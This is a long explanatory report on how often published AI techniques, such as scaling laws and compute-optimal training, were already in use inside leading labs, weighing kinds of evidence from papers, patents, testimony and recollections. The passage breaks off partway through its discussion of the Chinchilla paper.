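# How often published AI techniques were already in use inside leading labs

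## What counts as prior use inside a lab, and what can prove it?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies build the strongest ones and employ many of the people who invent new ways of building them. Some of these inventions appear in scientific papers, while others stay inside the company for months or years. So when a university group or a small firm publishes a technique that makes models more capable, a larger developer may already have been using it. In that case, even a famous paper may have changed less than people assume.

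A *leading lab* is a developer at or near the frontier of AI capability at the time in question. OpenAI, Google (with its research arm DeepMind) and Anthropic qualify in 2026, though the list changes over time. An *outsider* is a university group, smaller company, open-source group or follower developer that was not a leading lab at the time. *Prior internal use* is a lab's use of a technique in its own research or products before anyone had published it. "Use" is the difficult word to define because it covers very different degrees of commitment.

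### How developers build a language model

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to make the true next tokens more probable. The average error on this task is the *loss*. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further, in *post-training*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists web documents, code, images, audio and video for pretraining, then instruction data, reinforcement-learning data and human-preference data for post-training. *Compute* is the amount of calculation this training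 takes, which developers count in floating-point operations.

Several techniques concern the pretraining stage. A *scaling law* is an equation, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the equation L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Loss falls as compute grows because b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI fitted the curve to smaller models, trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it predicted the full model's loss accurately. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper gave the best-known answer to a related problem, how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a routing component sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks,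 so total size can grow much faster than the compute per token.

Other techniques belong mostly to post-training. *Preference tuning* trains a model on human or AI judgments of which answers are better. In its best-known form, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a second model typically learns to predict the human judgments, and its scores serve as the reward. A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Reinforcement learning on chains of thought* rewards a model when its written reasoning ends in the right result, so the patterns of reasoning that lead to right answers become more frequent. *Distillation* trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a small model on those of a large one.

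### Idea, test, training run, product

A technique can be in any of four states inside a lab: someone has had the idea; someone has tested it, usually on small models; the lab has relied on it in a major training run; or the lab has shipped it in a product. Many ideas never get past a test. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running Google DeepMind in August 2026, has compared the lab's research to a funnel in which many researchers explore algorithms, architectures and training methods at the wide end, and only what survives testing goes into a Gemini model. His account appears in *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), a summary of two interviews published by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技.

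A failed test on a small model wastes little, but a major training run is expensive and, as OpenAI pointed out about GPT-4, too large to tune extensively by trial and error. Whoever approves a new technique for such a run has to trust that its small-scale results will carry over. A lab that has used a technique in a flagship model therefore knows much more about it than a lab that has only tested it.

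Who was first depends on which state one means. In an invented case, an outsider publishes a technique in August 2021.

| State | Outsider | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | November 2020 | January 2021 | February 2021 |
| First test | July 2021 | March 2021 | June 2021 |
| Major training run | never | October 2021 | September 2021 |
| Product | never | December 2021 | March 2022 |

The outsider had the idea first. Lab A was the first to test the technique, Lab B was the first to rely on it in a major run, and Lab A was the first to sell it. If a test counts as use, employees of both labs could truthfully say they were using the technique before the paper came out, though neither lab had used it in a major run by then. Under the definition of prior internal use given above, a test is the minimum that qualifies, so an idea alone is not enough.

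GPT-4 shows a similar gap. It finished training in August 2022, according to the system card (a safety document) that OpenAI attached to its technical report. *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), a survey, gives its release date as March 14, 2023. The techniques used in GPT-4's pretraining had therefore reached the third state about seven months before OpenAI announced the model. The date GPT-4 first reached users is less certain, because some people used it without knowing. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft later revealed that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, had been GPT-4 all along.

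The whole path from research to release seems to take longer at Google. Kavukcuoglu said that each generation of Gemini takes at least a year of research, during which Google may have released six other models. He also said that his teams had chosen the research directions for the autumn 2026 releases six or seven months earlier.

Test models sometimes become products. *Google DeepMind Gemini*, a commentator's running log, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in March 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model Google had announced two weeks earlier, was "just part of a scaling ladder experiment", meaning one of a series of progressively larger trial models. It turned out far stronger than its builders expected. Yi Tay, a Google DeepMind researcher, co-led training of the Gemini model that reached the gold-medal standard at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.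 Tay (2025), in *2025 introspections*, wrote that the model launched shortly afterward as Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list dates the Deep Think card August 1.

### Lead time and counterfactual impact

*Lead time* is the interval between a lab's first internal use of a technique and the first adequate public description of it by anyone. "Adequate" means detailed enough for a competent outside team to reproduce the technique, so a product launch or a hint in an interview does not qualify. A lead time means little unless the reader knows which state of use it is measured from. In the invented case, Lab A's lead time is five months if measured from its first test, but minus two months if measured from its major training run, which came after the public description.

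*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened because a paper appeared and what would have happened without it. A long lead time at one lab lowers the paper's impact on that lab, but it is much weaker evidence about the paper's impact on other labs, which may have known nothing about the technique. An earlier test also doesn't prove that the paper had no impact on the lab that ran the test. Lab B tried the technique in June, but the outsider's August paper might still have persuaded it to use the technique in its September run.

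Unpublished techniques also spread between labs when staff change jobs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki on where researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went: a quarter to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These people take what they know with them, whatever their contracts say about using it. A technique could therefore be common practice at several labs before anyone adequately describes it in public, and finding it at two labs does not establish that each invented it independently.

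### From detailed papers to model cards

Between about 2017 and 2020, an outsider could learn much of what a leading lab was doing by reading its papers. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, describes the normal routine, drawing on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community from 2019 to 2021. Researchers changed a model's architecture or training, measured the effect on standard tasks and wrote up the results, and their peers expected them to put the code online promptly. Corporate labs sometimes considered publications in promotion decisions, which gave employees a personal reason to publish.

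OpenAI was already departing from parts of this routine. It released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the weaker versions, and offered GPT-3 through a controlled interface. In both cases it restricted access to the trained model but still disclosed the method, which for GPT-3 it described in a long research paper.

With GPT-4, OpenAI also withheld most details of how it built the model. It disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer (the network design that Google researchers had published in 2017), trained on public and licensed data and then with RLHF. It gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety, and said it planned to share more with selected third parties. For later models, outsiders have had to piece together details from system cards, launch posts and model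 pages, a shift that *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had also introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", a line reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. If the embargo works as reported, a strategic paper from DeepMind describes something the lab had already tested at least six months before releasing it.

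A broader measure suggests that the industry has become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, reported an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition added new indicators and companies. For dating a technique, the gaps on particular topics matter more than the average. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists training data and training compute, two of the most useful things to know for this purpose, among the four topics on which the entire industry is opaque.

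A lab's own papers are often enough to establish when it had a technique from before 2021, but the evidence for techniques from after 2023 is usually worse.

### Seven kinds of evidence

The ranking below reflects two things: how far a stranger can check the evidence, and how much the person supplying it stands to gain.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can establish at best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training dates in a lab's own papers | Reliance on a named technique by a stated date |
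| 2 | Model weights released later | The architecture of a finished model |
| 3 | Patent filing dates | A worked-out idea by a certain day |
| 4 | Court records | Any state, from sworn testimony or internal documents |
| 5 | Press reports from insiders | Any state, on the word of several unnamed people |
| 6 | Researchers' recollections | Any state, on the word of one participant |
| 7 | Rivals' guesses | Nothing alone, though a guess may suggest where to look |

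The August 2022 date for GPT-4 is a good example of the first kind, and OpenAI had no obvious motive to misstate it. But the date is for the model as a whole, and OpenAI did not disclose most of the techniques used in it. Some training also very probably continued after the model had "finished" in August. OpenAI wrote that it had used data from earlier models such as ChatGPT to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts, and ChatGPT opened to the public only in November 2022. The August date is therefore reasonably safe for pretraining but doubtful for any later training.

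Anyone can inspect the structure of a model whose weights have been released. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has sections on architecture, pretraining and post-training for reasoning, topics the GPT-4 report barely covers. But weights reveal little about how or when the developer trained a model, and the design of one model released in 2025 does not prove what a different flagship model contained two years earlier.

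A lab cannot quietly change the date of a patent application. Google's transformer patent goes back to an application filed in May 2017, a few weeks before the paper appeared that June. But a filing proves only that the applicant had the idea, not that it used the invention in a product. The lack of a patent proves nothing about prior use, because AI researchers seldom patent the techniques they publish, though industry labs sometimes do, as Shevlane noted.

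Court testimony has the advantage that witnesses can be punished for lying, but it is limited by what they remember and what lawyers ask. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records the sworn testimony that OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist gave in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Sutskever answered many questions with some version of "I don't remember". Asked whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a particular internal review, he said he did not know. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed that review, he said he had once thought he knew, but only secondhand. Lawyers also ask about what will win the case, which here meant Altman's dismissal, the board and Sutskever's shares. Information about training methods emerges only if it happens to come up.

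The report on DeepMind's embargo belongs to the fifth kind. It relied on seven current and former scientists at the lab, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). That is a lot of sources for a story of this type, but readers cannot tell which of them saw the policy firsthand or which had left on bad terms.

This report ranks recollections below press reports because nobody has cross-checked them and the speaker nearly always has a stake, though one could argue for the reverse order because the speaker is at least named. Vlad Feinberg, who leads pretraining for Gemini, recalled on a podcast that five people had carried Gemini 2.0, working in shifts between Silicon Valley and Paris for 40 days. In the same conversation, which CSDN's *40天不睡、5人死磕，DeepMind主管爆Gemini大战DeepSeek惨烈内幕* retells, he complained that a newspaper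 had left Google's best model out of a comparison with the Chinese lab DeepSeek. His memory may be accurate, but he was also defending his team's reputation.

Outsiders' guesses can be badly wrong even when they are carefully reasoned. In March 2023 *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* estimated that GPT-4 had about 17 trillion parameters, which would have needed about 28 trillion tokens of training text. The estimate applied published scaling laws to the loss curve in OpenAI's report, assuming that the same laws held and that code and ordinary language behave alike. Later press reports about GPT-4's architecture suggested a far smaller model. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis put Google's chance of returning to the frontier at zero. Within about three months Google had released four Gemini 4 models, one of which ranked third in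 the world on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If Kavukcuoglu's dates are right, the research choices behind those models were some months old when SemiAnalysis wrote.

Each case gets one of three verdicts based on these ranks. A case is *documented* when evidence of the first four kinds is about the technique itself, *credibly reported* when it relies on press accounts with several sources, and *only claimed* when it relies on recollections or guesses.

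### A trace of undisclosed work

Outsiders may see little of a technique that a lab already uses. Tay, who works on post-training and on using AI to improve AI, writes on his personal homepage that in 2026 he "co-invented a new paradigm that is widely adopted in latest Gemini releases", naming Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash. He does not say what the paradigm is. Searches of preprints, news and the web in early December 2026 found no paper describing it, but they were not exhaustive, and a method without a public name is hard to search for.

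Taken at face value, the sentence places a technique in the fourth state. Google DeepMind dates its model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash to September 2, 2026, so the technique went from invention to product in about eight months at most. Counting only from the product, its lead time had reached three months by early December and was still growing. But this is evidence of the sixth kind, an inventor's description of his own invention. "Paradigm" might mean a new method of training or a modest change to an old one. Someone else may also have published the same technique under another name, which would shorten or eliminate the lead time. The verdict therefore has to be "only claimed".

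### Cases that never enter the count

We at least know that Tay's paradigm exists, even if we don't know what it is. Most techniques that labs keep secret are never mentioned publicly, so nobody can count them. Their absence distorts estimates of lead times, though not necessarily of the share of published techniques that labs already had, since that share excludes unpublished techniques. A lead time can be measured only once it has ended, so a technique that a lab began using in 2024 and that reaches the public in 2029 will be missing from every estimate made in between. Averages over finished cases are therefore too short. The policy reported at DeepMind would make this worse because, according to Nolan, the papers that became hardest to publish include those that might reveal commercially valuable techniques.

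Estimates of how many published techniques were already in use can be too low or too high. Suppose outsiders publish 100 techniques, 40 of which leading labs were already using. If good evidence surfaces for 15, a strict count gives 15%. If lab employees also claim 35 more, some of which they had only discussed, a count that accepts every claim gives 50%. The true figure lies between the two, but researchers couldn't tell where from this data.

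Labs and their staff have reasons to claim prior use. A reputation for being ahead attracts recruits and investors, and "we had that already" is easy to say when the proof is confidential. In a January 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Tay argued that the closed labs' advantage is growing because their researchers keep finding new tricks that work well with the old ones. He may well be right, but listeners should know that he was also recruiting for his team in Singapore. On the other hand, a lab that wants to protect a method has good reason to stay silent when someone else publishes it.

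Evidence of failed attempts is even harder to find. Fortune (2026) reported that Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026, then missed release targets in June and mid-July. Outsiders could see that setback because Google had named the model publicly. When a researcher tries a technique on a small model, gets no benefit and moves on, there is normally no trace. Without that history, it is hard to judge how much a later paper on the same technique would help the lab. The paper would be very useful to a lab that gave up because it lacked a detail the paper supplies, but useless to one that found the technique stops working in large models. Both attempts would count as "tested before publication" if they were known.

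The evidence is also biased toward famous techniques. Journalists and historians investigate the origins of techniques that turned out to matter, such as scaling laws and reinforcement learning on chains of thought. These are also the techniques that several well-funded groups had the most reason to try early, so prior use is probably more common among them than among techniques from the thousands of ordinary papers whose history nobody has investigated.

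## Who first found that models improve predictably with scale?

The discovery of scaling laws is unusually well documented in public. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese search company Baidu, showed that error falls along a smooth curve as training data grows. Twenty-five months later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, showed similar curves for data, model size and compute. Most people credit the OpenAI paper with the discovery. Dario Amodei, who worked at both companies and now runs Anthropic, recalls noticing the pattern years before either paper.

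### What a power law predicts

The curves in both papers are power laws, equations of the form L = A·x^(−α). L is the error, x is the amount of data, parameters or compute, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. Multiplying x by ten multiplies L by 10^(−α), whatever the starting point. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line, and α is its steepness.

For large models trained on D tokens of text, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss as L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095. The equation gives a loss of 2.82 with one billion tokens, 2.26 with ten billion, and 1.82 with 100 billion, which is well beyond the 23 billion they had. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 20%, so the second increase lowers it by a smaller amount than the first.

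A 20% fall in loss is a bigger improvement than it may sound. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the true next token. A fall from 2.82 to 2.26 therefore raises the typical probability from about 6% to about 10%, and a further fall to 1.82 raises it to about 16%.

Small differences in the exponent have very large effects on cost. The last two columns below follow from the published exponents by arithmetic.

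| What grows | Task | α | Error left after tenfold growth | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (Hestness) | Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | 10× |
| Data (Hestness) | Translation | 0.128 | 74% | 225× |
| Data (Hestness) | Predicting words | 0.0656 | 86% | 39,000× |
| Data (Kaplan) | Predicting tokens | 0.095 | 80% | 1,500× |
| Parameters (Kaplan) | Predicting tokens | 0.076 | 84% | 9,000× |
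| Compute (Kaplan) | Predicting tokens | 0.050 | 89% | 1,000,000× |

The tasks use different measures of error, so halving the error on one is not equivalent to halving it on another. The last column also assumes that the line stays straight, which it can't do forever because some error is irreducible. For example, nobody could predict every next word of a text.

### From Bell Labs to Baidu

Researchers were fitting curves like these long before anyone built a large language model. In 1993, Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs could spend up to three weeks testing one change to their best handwritten-digit network on 60,000 examples. Engineers saved time by comparing candidates on a small sample, but the one that did best there was not always the best on the full set. Cortes and colleagues instead trained each candidate on several small samples, fitted a power law plus a constant to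 its error, and extrapolated to estimate its error on the full set.

Others found similar curves in single applications. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which Banko and Brill trained systems on up to a billion words of text to choose between easily confused words, with results that look like a power law. But the shape of the curve was not settled. In 2017 Sun and colleagues concluded that accuracy in image classification rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, which is not a power law.

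The Baidu team tested whether power laws hold across deep learning, using four tasks: translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they took a leading model and divided its training data into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. They searched for the model size and settings that gave the lowest error on each subset, and fitted a curve through those best results. The speech data included 11,940 hours of recordings, and the largest speech model had 193 million parameters. The experiments took roughly 50 years of processing time on GPUs, the chips used to train most neural networks.

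Error followed a power law in all four tasks. The fitted equation was ε(m) = αm^β, where ε is the error, m is the amount of training data and β is negative. This β corresponds to −α above. Theory had mostly predicted a β of −0.5 or −1, but the measured values were closer to zero, mostly between −0.07 and −0.35. When a model's size was fixed, its error eventually levelled off as the data increased, so the team had to add a constant to the equation.

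A better architecture lowered the whole line but did not make it steeper. Two quite different word-prediction architectures had nearly the same exponent, which suggested that a lab could compare architectures on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones. The team also found that the best model size for a language task grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the data, and they proposed using the two curves to estimate how much compute a target accuracy would require. They did not fit an equation for error against compute.

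### Model size and compute

The Baidu method had an expensive flaw. To draw the curve, the team had to search for good settings at every scale, including the largest. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, removed this search by fixing in advance a rule for enlarging the model. The authors came mostly from MIT and Harvard. At the core of their method is one equation for both data and model size:

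error ≈ a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

Here n is the amount of data, m is now the number of parameters, and c is the error that remains however large both become. Either of the first two terms can limit performance on its own, so extra data helps little when the model is too small. The researchers tested the method, with an added adjustment for very small models, on six image datasets and three text datasets. In one test they fitted it only to models with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, then predicted the error of the larger ones. The mean error of these predictions was under 5% on a standard image dataset and a standard text dataset. However, their largest language model had only 41 million parameters.

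OpenAI worked on a much larger scale. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a separate power law for each factor, valid when the other factors were not holding the model back. Besides the data law above, they reported:

- L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10^19 operations)

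The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

The compute law was the major addition, because compute is what a lab pays for. It came with a rule for dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and data. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. DeepMind corrected this advice in 2022. Baidu and OpenAI disagreed from the start about how much data larger models need. If Baidu's 0.7 exponent is right, a language model ten times larger needs about 27 times the data. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI calculated that about 5.5 times would be enough to avoid overfitting, and that even less would make the best use of compute.

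Kaplan and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the September 2019 MIT paper appeared after they had completed their own work. If so, OpenAI had its results at least four months before publishing them in January 2020. The training text included web links collected up to October 2018, so the experiments they published can hardly have started before then. OpenAI's lead time on the compute law was therefore between four and 15 months. The case counts as documented because the evidence is a lab's own paper, but the researchers had an interest in not appearing to follow someone else, and "completed" is a loose word, since they evidently kept revising the paper.

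### What Amodei remembers

Amodei joined Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory in November 2014, according to a 2025 profile in Big Technology, a technology newsletter. He was a biophysicist new to AI, and his first project was speech recognition. Ten years later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described treating network size and the amount of data as separate dials, and said the models kept improving as he and his colleagues turned them up. "I didn't measure things precisely in those days," he said. He and his colleagues had an "informal sense" of the effect, and he thought it might be peculiar to speech.

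Part of what Amodei remembers is on record. He was the first author of Baidu's paper on its Deep Speech 2 system, released as a preprint in December 2015. Hestness and colleagues cite it as earlier evidence of a power law, because it reports that a 68-million-parameter model made steadily fewer errors as its training data grew. So Baidu kept this observation private for about a year at most. His recollection is the only evidence that he also expected the same to happen in other fields.

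His second recollection concerns a memo written at OpenAI, which he joined in 2016 after a spell at Google. In February 2026 he described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei*. He said he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, arguing that clever methods matter much less than a short list of basic ingredients. He thinks he listed seven:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
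3. the quality and breadth of the data
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
6. and 7. techniques that keep the numbers inside the network stable, such as normalization

The memo covered robotics and game-playing as well as language. He described it as a hypothesis about what matters, with no equation for predicting how much a given amount of compute would improve a model. It therefore doesn't count as prior internal use.

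The date is slightly doubtful too. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the memo, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have meant the internal results, which he first saw in 2017, according to his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. His accounts also differ on when he became convinced. He placed it between 2014 and 2017 on the podcast, but told the investment firm a16z that the moment for him was GPT-2, in 2019. He told Patel that when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019" he put the odds at 50/50.

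These versions are compatible if he held a general belief by 2017 and saw measured curves in 2019. The 2019 date also fits the period of OpenAI's experiments. But founders of successful companies tend to remember their early convictions as firmer than they were, so a private scaling law before 2018 is "only claimed".

### The route from Baidu to OpenAI

At least three people connect OpenAI's work to Baidu's, including Amodei and Rewon Child. Both are among the OpenAI paper's ten authors, and Amodei is credited with guidance throughout the project. Child had earlier co-written a 2017 Baidu paper on speech recognition, and the Baidu scaling team modeled one of its systems on that work. Neither Amodei nor Child co-wrote the Baidu scaling paper.

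The bibliography of *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) lists Heewoo Jun as a co-author of both the 2017 Baidu paper and an October 2020 paper by Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, in which OpenAI extended scaling laws to images, video and mathematics. OpenAI later used the 2020 paper's idea of adding a constant for irreducible loss when it predicted GPT-4's final loss. It made that prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any results from the run.

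Google also hired from the Baidu team, so two leading labs employed people who had produced the Baidu curves. Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou, two more co-authors of the Baidu scaling paper, also co-wrote Google's T5 language model paper, published in October 2019.

The OpenAI result was not an independent discovery, because Kaplan and colleagues cited the Baidu paper and called work of its kind "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". The overlap between OpenAI and the MIT group in 2019 looks more like simultaneous discovery, but both groups had read the Baidu paper.

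### The dispute over credit

Amodei's 2024 podcast interview restarted an argument over whether Baidu had found scaling laws first. The *South China Morning Post* covered the argument in an article that survives in reworded form as Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*. In November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, 虎嗅网's *百度最狠前员工* (2026) repeated the claim, tracing the intuition behind scaling laws to Baidu and crediting Amodei with naming them at OpenAI.

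Baidu's paper came first, and it covered more than people who credit OpenAI tend to assume. It included word-level and character-level language models, so OpenAI was not the first to find the pattern in language. Baidu's fitted curves were also scaling laws in the sense defined earlier.

The same standard weakens Baidu's claim, however. If a fitted power law for error against data is enough, Bell Labs had one 24 years earlier. Baidu's new contribution was evidence that such laws hold across very different deep learning tasks and designs, which made the laws worth relying on.

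There is also a good argument for crediting OpenAI. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the subject as essentially about how to divide compute between model size and data. Baidu had worked out part of this but had no compute law, and its language models used older recurrent designs rather than transformers. A manager could have used the Baidu paper to predict the effect of more data, but would have needed the OpenAI paper to plan a training run on a fixed budget, even though its advice on the split between model size and data turned out to be wrong.

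Baidu probably deserves credit for establishing that models improve predictably with scale, and OpenAI for turning that finding into a planning tool. Dividing the credit by country does not help much, because the Baidu work came from a laboratory in California and some of its staff went on to do the later work in the same region.

### Why so few labs acted

From December 2017 anyone could read that larger datasets and models would bring predictable gains, but few labs changed course. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) recounts that most researchers before the 2020s were looking for better architectures. Amodei remembers the same of 2014, when people kept telling him that the necessary algorithms did not exist yet.

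Baidu did not follow up with a giant language model, even though Greg Diamos, who co-wrote the paper, told Big Technology that scaling was "the most significant discovery I've seen in my life", and the laboratory's head, Andrew Ng, had a budget of $100 million. The laboratory broke up amid fights over control of its technology. Its approach had not clearly won out within Baidu either. *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* (成, 2026) reports that the Silicon Valley group narrowly lost a speech recognition contest to Baidu's engineers in Beijing.

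OpenAI bet on scale with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in the OpenAI scaling paper. By Big Technology's account, OpenAI gave Amodei 50–60% of the whole company's compute to build it, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Finding the scaling curve would have cost far less. Baidu's experiments took 50 years of GPU time, or about 440,000 hours, which would have cost less than $1 million at an assumed price of one or two dollars an hour.

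The curve did not guarantee that a model of GPT-3's size would succeed. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws contradicted each other if extended far enough, and they estimated that the laws would break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 used about 3,600, which is within that range. Even Amodei, by his own account, had thought a year earlier that the odds of success were 50-50.

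DeepMind announced Gopher, its first language model larger than GPT-3, in December 2021, four years after the Baidu paper, though it may have trained the model well before that. By the time of the announcement, GPT-3 had been public for a year and a half, and other labs could use its results as evidence that the scaling curve held.

One could object that the missing factor was still knowledge, but of a different kind. The Baidu paper gave readers good reason to be discouraged about language, which had the smallest exponents of the four tasks. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy". The curve did not show that a lower loss would bring new abilities such as translation or writing code, and Kaplan and colleagues still listed whether it would as an open question in 2020. Some people who followed AI closely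 in those years took the same public evidence to mean that the cost of training was rising so fast that progress would soon have to stop.

This objection has some merit, but it only moves the date to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 with a paper. GPT-2 gave the first strong sign that lower loss brings broader abilities, so outsiders could see both the curve and a reason to care about it more than a year before GPT-3. During that time, OpenAI's knowledge advantage was the compute law, which it kept private for at most 15 months. OpenAI differed from other labs in its willingness to use more than half of its compute on a bet that they could also have made.

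## Did the leading labs know how to balance model size and data before the Chinchilla paper?

OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper gave wrong advice on how to use a compute budget, and nobody publicly corrected it for 26 months. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected it in March 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and trained a model called Chinchilla to test the correction. A lab that had privately found the error before then had good reason to start training smaller models on more text, so the models that labs built in those 26 months are evidence of what they knew.

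### One budget, two answers

Training a language model takes roughly C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. If C is fixed, doubling the number of parameters means halving the number of tokens.

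Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size N grows with compute C as N ∝ C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues, in the Chinchilla paper, estimated N ∝ C^0.50. The corresponding exponents for the amount of training text are 0.27 and 0.50.

| Increase in compute | OpenAI: model, text | DeepMind: model, text |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5.4×, 1.9× | 3.2×, 3.2× |
| 100× | 29×, 3.5× | 10×, 10× |
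| 1,000× | 155×, 6.5× | 32×, 32× |

Under OpenAI's exponents, larger models should read fewer and fewer tokens per parameter. Under DeepMind's, the ratio stays at about 20.

DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the exponent relating the best model size to compute. One method used nine fixed compute budgets. For each budget, the team trained models of many sizes, each on as much text as the budget allowed, and plotted final loss against size. In every plot, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones had trained on too little text. This best size grew with the budget, with an exponent of 0.49. The other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.46.

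### Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind's earlier flagship, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion = 5.0 × 10^23 operations. The Chinchilla paper's results implied that the best model for that budget had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 5.9 × 10^23 operations by the same rough formula. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

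| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual recall, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. In 2021, forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that score more than a year before that date.

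Some of the improvement had other causes. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and kept a more precise copy of its weights, and these changes clearly helped in a trial on a 680-million-parameter model. Training on four times as much text also made it more likely that some of the test questions were in the training data. DeepMind made a cleaner comparison at a smaller scale, using 10^21 operations, less than a five-hundredth of Gopher's budget. It trained a 4.7-billion-parameter model, about the size OpenAI's law recommended, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model on more text, and the smaller model performed better.

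### Where OpenAI's calculation went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed OpenAI's schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the weights. Developers usually raise the rate during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until training ends. OpenAI had used one long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. The rate had not finished falling by then, so the losses were higher than a shorter run with a schedule to match its length would have reached.

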